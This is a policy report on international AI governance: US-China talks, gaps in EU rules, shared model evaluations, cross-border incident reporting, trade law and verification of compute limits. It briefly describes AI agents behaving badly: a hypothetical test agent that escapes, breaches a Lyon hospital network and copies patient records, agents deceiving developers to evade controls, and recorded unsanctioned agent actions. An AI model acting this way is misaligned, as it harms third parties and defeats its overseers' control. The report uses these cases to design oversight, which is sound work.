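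American experts disagree about how ambitious the new talks should be. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would limit China's AI development somewhat and American capabilities modestly. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hopes for a way to manage crises, with red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both proposals too ambitious for now. They recommend a regular exchange between technical experts on how to test models and reduce risks, without bargaining or discussion of chip controls.

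Their version is the easiest to start. Chinese testers could learn how Americans check whether a model helps with biological weapons, and improve their own tests, even if the two governments agreed on nothing else. Such an exchange of good practice could also give each side some of the confidence it would need before accepting any limit. But it would do little about a race in which each side gains by moving faster, and a government might learn enough about the other's tests to defeat them.

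The choice of forum could also cause trouble. The first session took place within trade talks that covered tariffs. This gave the AI dialogue powerful sponsors, above all Bessent, but makes it harder to keep AI safety separate from what each side wants in the trade dispute. If the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027, broke down, the AI dialogue could end too.

So far the two countries have held a first session of talks, planned more and begun but not finished a warning channel. That is more than they had at the start of the year, but it has not changed what any developer must do before releasing a model.

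### Two invitations to everyone else

Both governments are also gathering partners. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with its headquarters in Shanghai. At the World AI Conference there a year later, Xi called for shared rules and technical standards. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the conference, mostly in the Global South.

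China can offer these countries capable models, which its companies publish for anyone to run for free. Many of these countries have complained at the UN about a lack of technology and training. But partnerships that spread Chinese models and technical standards would not necessarily make the models safer. MacCarthy and Schonander think the proposed organisation should proceed, if at all, separately from the talks on AI risks.

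The United States has concentrated on the hardware behind AI. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supplies of minerals, chips and computing infrastructure, with partners including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Another US-led supply-chain accord followed in November 2026. Such agreements can affect who is able to train a frontier model, and they could one day give members a way to enforce safety rules, but Pax Silica itself contains none. A European government might join to get cheaper chips, but membership would not give it a say in how developers test their models.

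## How could international arrangements fill the gaps in EU rules?

Shared testing, a common incident report and linked technical standards could close several gaps in EU rules within a few years, and some of this would not require a new treaty. Other gaps are harder to close. Only the US government can promise that American models will stay available or open a laboratory in San Francisco to inspectors. The most ambitious proposal would make market access depend on a country's AI rules and would probably provoke American retaliation.

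| Gap | Arrangement | Legal basis | Who must agree | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Office has few testers and can't enter laboratories abroad | Shared evaluations and recognition of results | The AI Act's rules on outside experts and confidential exchanges | The Commission and partner institutes; Washington for unreleased models | One regulator inherits another's mistakes |
| Warnings arrive late or not at all | A common report and a duty to warn affected countries | The Code of Practice, later a convention | Developers, then governments | Somebody has to notice the incident |
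| Each regime wants its own paperwork | Linked standards and a shared core report | EU rules on harmonised standards; regulators' guidance | Standards bodies and each regulator | The same document faces different legal tests |
| A foreign government can cut off access | Promises of notice and continued supply | An agreement with the United States | Washington and the EU | National security exceptions |
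| Some developers work under lax rules | Certification of jurisdictions | A new organisation and national import laws | Several large markets | Retaliation |

### Sharing evaluations

Under a mutual recognition agreement, one jurisdiction accepts another's tests or certificates. Such an agreement would let the AI Office's small evaluation unit use work done elsewhere. If five public institutes each want 20 business days with a new model and take turns, testing lasts 100 business days, almost five months. If they instead divide the subjects among themselves and accept each other's results, the developer has to support each test only once.

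Article 39 of the AI Act allows the EU to recognise foreign testing bodies by agreement, but only for high-risk systems that need an outside certificate. Frontier models don't need one, so the AI Office would have to recognise foreign test results rather than the bodies that produce them. The AI Office may appoint outside experts for its own evaluations, and Article 78 lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that guarantee secrecy. The British AI Security Institute could therefore test whether a model helps with pathogens and send the Commission the results without a treaty, if the developer agreed or British law allowed it.

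The institutes would first need a common method, because they found in joint exercises that small differences in method can change a score. Regulators would also do well to accept the institutes' measurements but decide for themselves whether the risk is acceptable. If a model completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks, British and European officials can accept the figure and still disagree about whether it is too high.

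Recognition could also help during a cut-off like the one in June. If an American order barred foreigners from accessing a model, American testers could run European tests on it and send back the scores, unless the US government restricted the scores too.

Aviation shows the danger of relying on someone else's checks. European and American authorities normally accept many of each other's safety checks on new aircraft. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, investigators found that the American regulator had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing. The European agency then did its own review before letting the aircraft fly again. An agreement on AI would need to give each party a similar right to retest models that another party has already checked.

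None of this gives the EU access to a model that an American developer keeps in its laboratory. An American regulator could examine such a model if Congress gave it the power, and the EU could then ask for the results. Trager and colleagues prefer to leave inspections of companies to domestic regulators because states with frontier developers fear that foreign inspectors would learn their secrets.

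### An incident that starts in San Francisco and ends in Lyon

Reporting rules often depend on harm that the developer can't see. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident mostly covers harm that has already happened. Under California's law, the theft of a model's weights has to be reported only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. But the thief would cause that harm somewhere else, possibly months later.

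Suppose an American developer is testing an unreleased agent. A faulty setting lets the agent reach the internet, enter the network of the hospital in Lyon and copy patients' records. Nobody is injured and no equipment fails. The table compares today's channels with a possible agreement under which developers send a short warning within 24 hours of discovering such an event and a full report later.

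| Day | Today | With a duty to warn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters the hospital's network | The same |
| 1 | The hospital notices an intrusion but doesn't know that AI is involved | The same |
| 7 | The developer finds the intrusion in its logs | The same |
| 8 | No AI report is due yet | The American contact point warns the French one, which tells the hospital what to look for |
| 12 | A report to the AI Office is due, if the developer signed the Code of Practice and accepts that it covers the test | A full report is due, and the AI Office shares it with French authorities |
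| 22 | A report to California is due, but only if the incident meets the state's definition | California uses the same report |

Today, the hospital must tell the French data protection authority about the stolen records within 72 hours of discovering the breach. Neither the hospital nor the authority knows that the developer has the agent's logs. California's definition of a reportable incident probably wouldn't cover the case unless the agent had deceived its developer to get around controls. Gomez and colleagues identify such deception as the only trigger in the definition that doesn't require confirmed harm. Even then, the report would go to California's authorities, who have no duty to tell the hospital in Lyon.

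The new duty would save the hospital days or weeks, but the hospital would still lose the first seven days, because a common form doesn't make a developer check its logs.

Much of the form for reporting an incident already exists in the Code of Practice, under which a report covers the dates, the chain of events, the model, the victims, the cause and the developer's response, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). The AI Office could invite signatories to add a 24-hour warning to the code, which would need their agreement but no new law. Governments could go further with a convention like the one they adopted in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It requires countries to notify others that could be affected by a nuclear accident, and the United States and China have both joined. A similar convention for AI would bind governments even where a developer had signed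 nothing, but a government that failed to notify others would face few direct penalties.

### Which incidents should count?

Gomez and colleagues suggest eight questions for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. A warning would go out before anyone had confirmed harm if a model helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if its weights were stolen or if its developer lost control of it. They borrow this idea from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report any case of smallpox. Small, related incidents would also be counted together, as they are under the EU's rules on digital failures at banks.

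The researchers applied their questions to ten incidents. Five called for international coordination, two for an alert and three for no international response. One of those three was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which suggests that even criteria written for this purpose can overlook a near miss. A case involving a misaligned autonomous agent called for only an alert, so a developer could still dispute how serious the Lyon incident was. The researchers also chose the incidents themselves, and ten are too few to estimate how often the questions fail.

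Reporting thresholds can easily be too high. California sets one at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A breach that affected 10,000 people could fall well below both. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes a dispute over whether developers should report all incidents and near misses, which could reveal patterns early but overwhelm the officials who read the reports. The British AI Security Institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents in ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. A quarterly summary would suit most such events, but those that reach someone else's systems would need an immediate warning.

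Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A duty to report each case across borders would be unworkable and intrusive. Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring the rate and issuing an alert when it changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. Developers would first have to agree on what to count.

### One safety report for several regulators

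A developer that sells worldwide may have to describe the same tests in a different format for each regulator. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) favour regulatory interoperability, which means deliberate overlap between rules, such as several countries' laws referring to the same standard. Google's philanthropic arm funded their work, and Google would benefit from less paperwork. Even so, the large number of standards is a real problem, since one dataset they cite lists more than 1,400 related to AI.

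International AI standards, which companies follow voluntarily, come mainly from a joint committee of ISO and IEC, two worldwide standards organisations. CEN and CENELEC write European standards and can adopt an international one unchanged. Once the Commission has requested a European standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal duties it covers.

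An international certificate doesn't prove that a company complies with the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, describes how an organisation should manage its AI based on its own objectives, while the Act aims to protect other people's health, safety and rights. European standards bodies have been writing a separate quality management standard for the Act. For frontier models, the Code of Practice serves much of the purpose that a harmonised standard might serve later.

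Regulators could still share most of a safety report. The common part could be the fixed-format evaluation summary that Christoph proposes, together with a description of the safeguards, and each regulator would add an annex for its own questions. Suppose a full report takes 1,000 hours of work, 70% of which is the same for five regulators. Five separate reports take 5,000 hours, while a shared report with five annexes takes

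700 + 5 × 300 = 2,200 hours

or less than half as long. The developer would need a public version for California and a confidential one for the AI Office.

Each regulator could accept the common part through its own guidance, much as countries accept pilot licences issued abroad. Trager and colleagues note that China recognises a foreign crew licence if the rules it was issued under meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. The EU has a similar rule. ICAO sets the standards but does not issue licences itself.

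But the same facts may satisfy one law and breach another, so regulators could still reach different conclusions from a shared report. Developers would also have an incentive to lobby for the common part of the report to require little information. Regulators could protect themselves by keeping the right to ask further questions.

### Promises of notice and continued supply

After the June cut-off, Henna Virkkunen said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and called for cooperation on powerful models, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). The Commission added that measures like the cut-off should not discriminate against partners. An assured-access agreement would turn these appeals into specific promises.

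The US government could promise 30 days' notice before it restricted a model that Europeans already used, except in an emergency. It could also let hospitals and power companies keep using their current versions during a dispute, and give ENISA and the AI Office standing permission to use restricted models. Anthropic's older models stayed available in June, so Washington might give up little by making a promise about versions already in use.

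The Commerce Department could create a licence exception for European users without a vote in Congress, but a later government could remove it just as easily. A treaty would be harder to abandon, but it would need the support of two-thirds of the US Senate. The Commission would negotiate for the EU, and a binding trade agreement would need approval from member states and usually the European Parliament. The Pentagon's supply arrangements with allied countries are a less formal precedent, and they let each side ask the other to prioritise its urgent defence orders.

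Almost any such agreement would contain a security exception. For example, World Trade Organization (WTO) treaties let a state take "any action which it considers necessary" for its essential security, as Trager and colleagues note. The government justified the June order on national security grounds, so it could have invoked such an exception. A government order would also override a supplier's contract.

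Europe could make the promise more reliable by offering something in return, such as assured maintenance of the Dutch lithography machines that chipmakers need. The United States may also want better protection against theft. In November, it and nine other countries, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration against the unauthorised transfer and misuse of AI technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) does not list the EU among the signatories. Europe might reasonably make a similar commitment in exchange for guaranteed access.

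### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization for developers that no strict regime covers. States would first agree on minimum standards for frontier AI. The organisation would then certify countries that had put these standards into law and could enforce them. Members would ban imports of products whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country, and might also refuse to sell chips to that country.

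A South Korean carmaker that used a model from an uncertified country would have to replace it before selling its cars in Europe. This would put pressure on the developer's government to improve its rules, even if the developer itself sold nothing in Europe.

The pressure on a country to join depends on the size of the club. Suppose that lax rules are worth €3 billion a year to a country that earns €20 billion from AI exports. If certified markets buy 10% of those exports, the country risks only €2 billion and has little reason to change. If they buy half, it risks €10 billion and has good reason to join. The organisation could also make enforcement of the import ban a condition of certification. Members normally have to act together to start enforcing rules, but under this condition enforcement would continue unless they acted together to stop it.

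Other fields offer some evidence for this approach. The share of countries complying with the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% by 2022. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure. They also report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when states founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. Better aircraft must explain much of that decline.

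The idea has a link to Brussels. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of its co-authors, now chairs the AI Act's scientific panel, as Uuk reports.

### Would trade law allow it?

Trager and colleagues think WTO rules would allow such trade restrictions. The rules permit measures that are necessary to protect life or health, as long as they don't discriminate arbitrarily or protect domestic companies in disguise. A panel would consider how important the goal was, how much the measure contributed to it and how far it restricted trade. It would also consider whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. An agreed international standard would strengthen the case for a restriction.

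The question about alternatives is the hardest for this proposal, because the import ban would exclude a careful developer whose government had weak rules, even though the EU could test the developer's model directly. In 1998, the WTO's appeal judges criticised the United States for a similar ban on shrimp from countries that didn't require American-style protection for sea turtles. The ban applied even to shrimp from boats that had used the right equipment. The judges accepted a revised version in 2001, after the United States agreed to recognise other programmes that were comparably effective. A certification scheme would probably need the same flexibility, and a separate route for careful companies would further reduce the risk of a successful legal challenge.

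Winning a WTO case might not resolve the dispute, because the losing country can block the ruling by appealing to an appeals body that has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

### Would the United States retaliate?

American law lets the president punish trade practices without waiting for the WTO. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 permits tariffs and other sanctions against practices that the government finds "unjustifiable", "unreasonable" or "discriminatory" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers urged Trump in July 2026 to use Section 301 against the EU's laws on large digital platforms. *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (CBS News, 2026) reported the same week that he had announced an investigation of fines on American technology companies.

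A certification scheme would offer another target for trade complaints. The closest parallel is the EU's carbon import tax, which also treats imports differently according to how foreigners made them. The US Trade Representative's office is considering whether the tax harms American producers, according to Law360's *USTR Probes EU Carbon Tax's Impact On US Trade*. In the think tank ITIF's *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, Nagrath (2026) already argues that the Act burdens American companies disproportionately and could weaken them against China. The paper is advocacy, but a government could easily base a trade complaint on it.

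The United States is the biggest problem for certification. It has no binding federal law on frontier safety, so a strict organisation would have to refuse to certify it. Europe would then have to either block the models that most of its chatbot users rely on or make an exception for the most important developers. Certification looks more useful against a smaller country that tries to attract developers with lax rules.

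### What could middle powers do by themselves?

Middle powers host no frontier developer but have markets or influence that developers care about. Together, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Canada and Australia have about 760 million people, compared with 450 million in the EU alone. A developer would find it much harder to leave all of these markets than just one.

Such a coalition would not need permission from the US or Chinese government to adopt a common testing method, run a joint incident desk or accept the same safety report. Its governments could also put the same terms in their own AI contracts, such as 60 days' notice of model changes and the right to share test results with each other. A developer would have to accept these terms to win the contracts, even if no member passed a new law. The coalition could not inspect an American laboratory, lift an American export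 control or stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights.

Support is growing for cooperation on AI among middle powers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that together they can preserve some independence. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls for Britain to help advance such cooperation. According to *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* (McElroy, 2026), similar thinking seemed to guide Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, on a visit to Europe in September.

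Sceptics doubt it would change much at the frontier. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who thinks middle powers should concentrate on how people use AI because their laws can't realistically constrain its developers. Schwab and colleagues accept that these states can't individually write binding treaties for frontier laboratories, but think they can build the practical machinery around such treaties. A shared testing method and an incident desk fit that description, and both would be useful even without a treaty.

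Keeping the coalition together could be harder than designing it. CEPA reports that the US Trade Representative has threatened countries that follow an "EU-style strategy" with the same measures as the EU. Four of the six possible members above signed the American declaration in November, and each might accept a private deal on chips or model access. Voluntary technical work is the safer place to start because Washington would have less reason to object to it than to a joint import ban.

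### Checking limits on training and use

Any agreement to limit AI needs a way to check compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides the task into two parts. Inspectors must confirm that a country used its declared computing as it claimed, and that nobody is doing large amounts of undeclared computing.

| Method | What it can show | What is feasible now | What needs research |
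|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What a developer says it trained, tested and released | Standard forms and signed statements | Ways to confirm them without revealing the model |
| Chip records | Who bought advanced chips and where they should be | Sales and customs records; no worldwide register | Secure identification of each chip |
| Data centre inspections | Whether chips, electricity use and logs match a declaration | Visits, if the host government agrees | Devices that check the work without exposing secrets |
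| Whistleblowers | Work missing from a declaration | Confidential channels | Mainly a legal problem |
| Functions built into chips | What a chip computed | Not ready for a treaty | Secure designs that rivals would trust |

The methods are most useful in combination. Suppose records show that a data centre has 20,000 H100 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, they could perform

20,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 6.2 × 10^25

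operations in 90 days. If the developer declares one training run of 2 × 10^25, inspectors still have to account for about two-thirds of the capacity. The developer may have used it to answer customers' requests or left some chips idle, and inspectors could compare its explanation with logs and electricity bills.

Limits on use are harder to check than limits on training. A large training run occupies many chips for weeks, while a prohibited use might involve only a few requests among millions. Inspectors would have to rely on logs or automatic filters, which raise the privacy problems that Ansari describes.

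Researchers disagree about how easily secret data centres could be detected. Katzke and Futerman expect satellites to reveal the largest ones, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes secret ones as difficult to detect and recommends tracking the chips instead. Trager and colleagues also suggest a register that gives every advanced chip its own number. Only a handful of companies make these chips, so governments could start with new ones, but millions are already in use.

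The more technical methods will take longer. Ansari's readiness scale allows two to three years for tools that mainly need integration or scaling up, and five to ten for those that still lack key components. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore lists research that must start early. It also warns that verification may be very hard to secure against highly capable AI, so a method that works today would need regular retesting.

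Secrecy is a problem for inspectors and for the people who help them. After the discovery of hidden nuclear sites in Iraq, the International Atomic Energy Agency began to use information from national intelligence services. It limited access to a few staff, made them sign non-disclosure agreements and did its own checks on the information. An AI inspectorate could handle tips the same way.

Whistleblowers can report breaches without any new technology, but they need protection in the country where they work. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. California's frontier AI law protects certain employees who report serious dangers to state or federal authorities, but it doesn't mention foreign regulators. An engineer in San Francisco who reported an undeclared training run to the EU's AI Office might therefore have less protection than one who reported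 it to California's attorney general. The EU and California could start by agreeing on a way for the attorney general to pass such reports to the AI Office.
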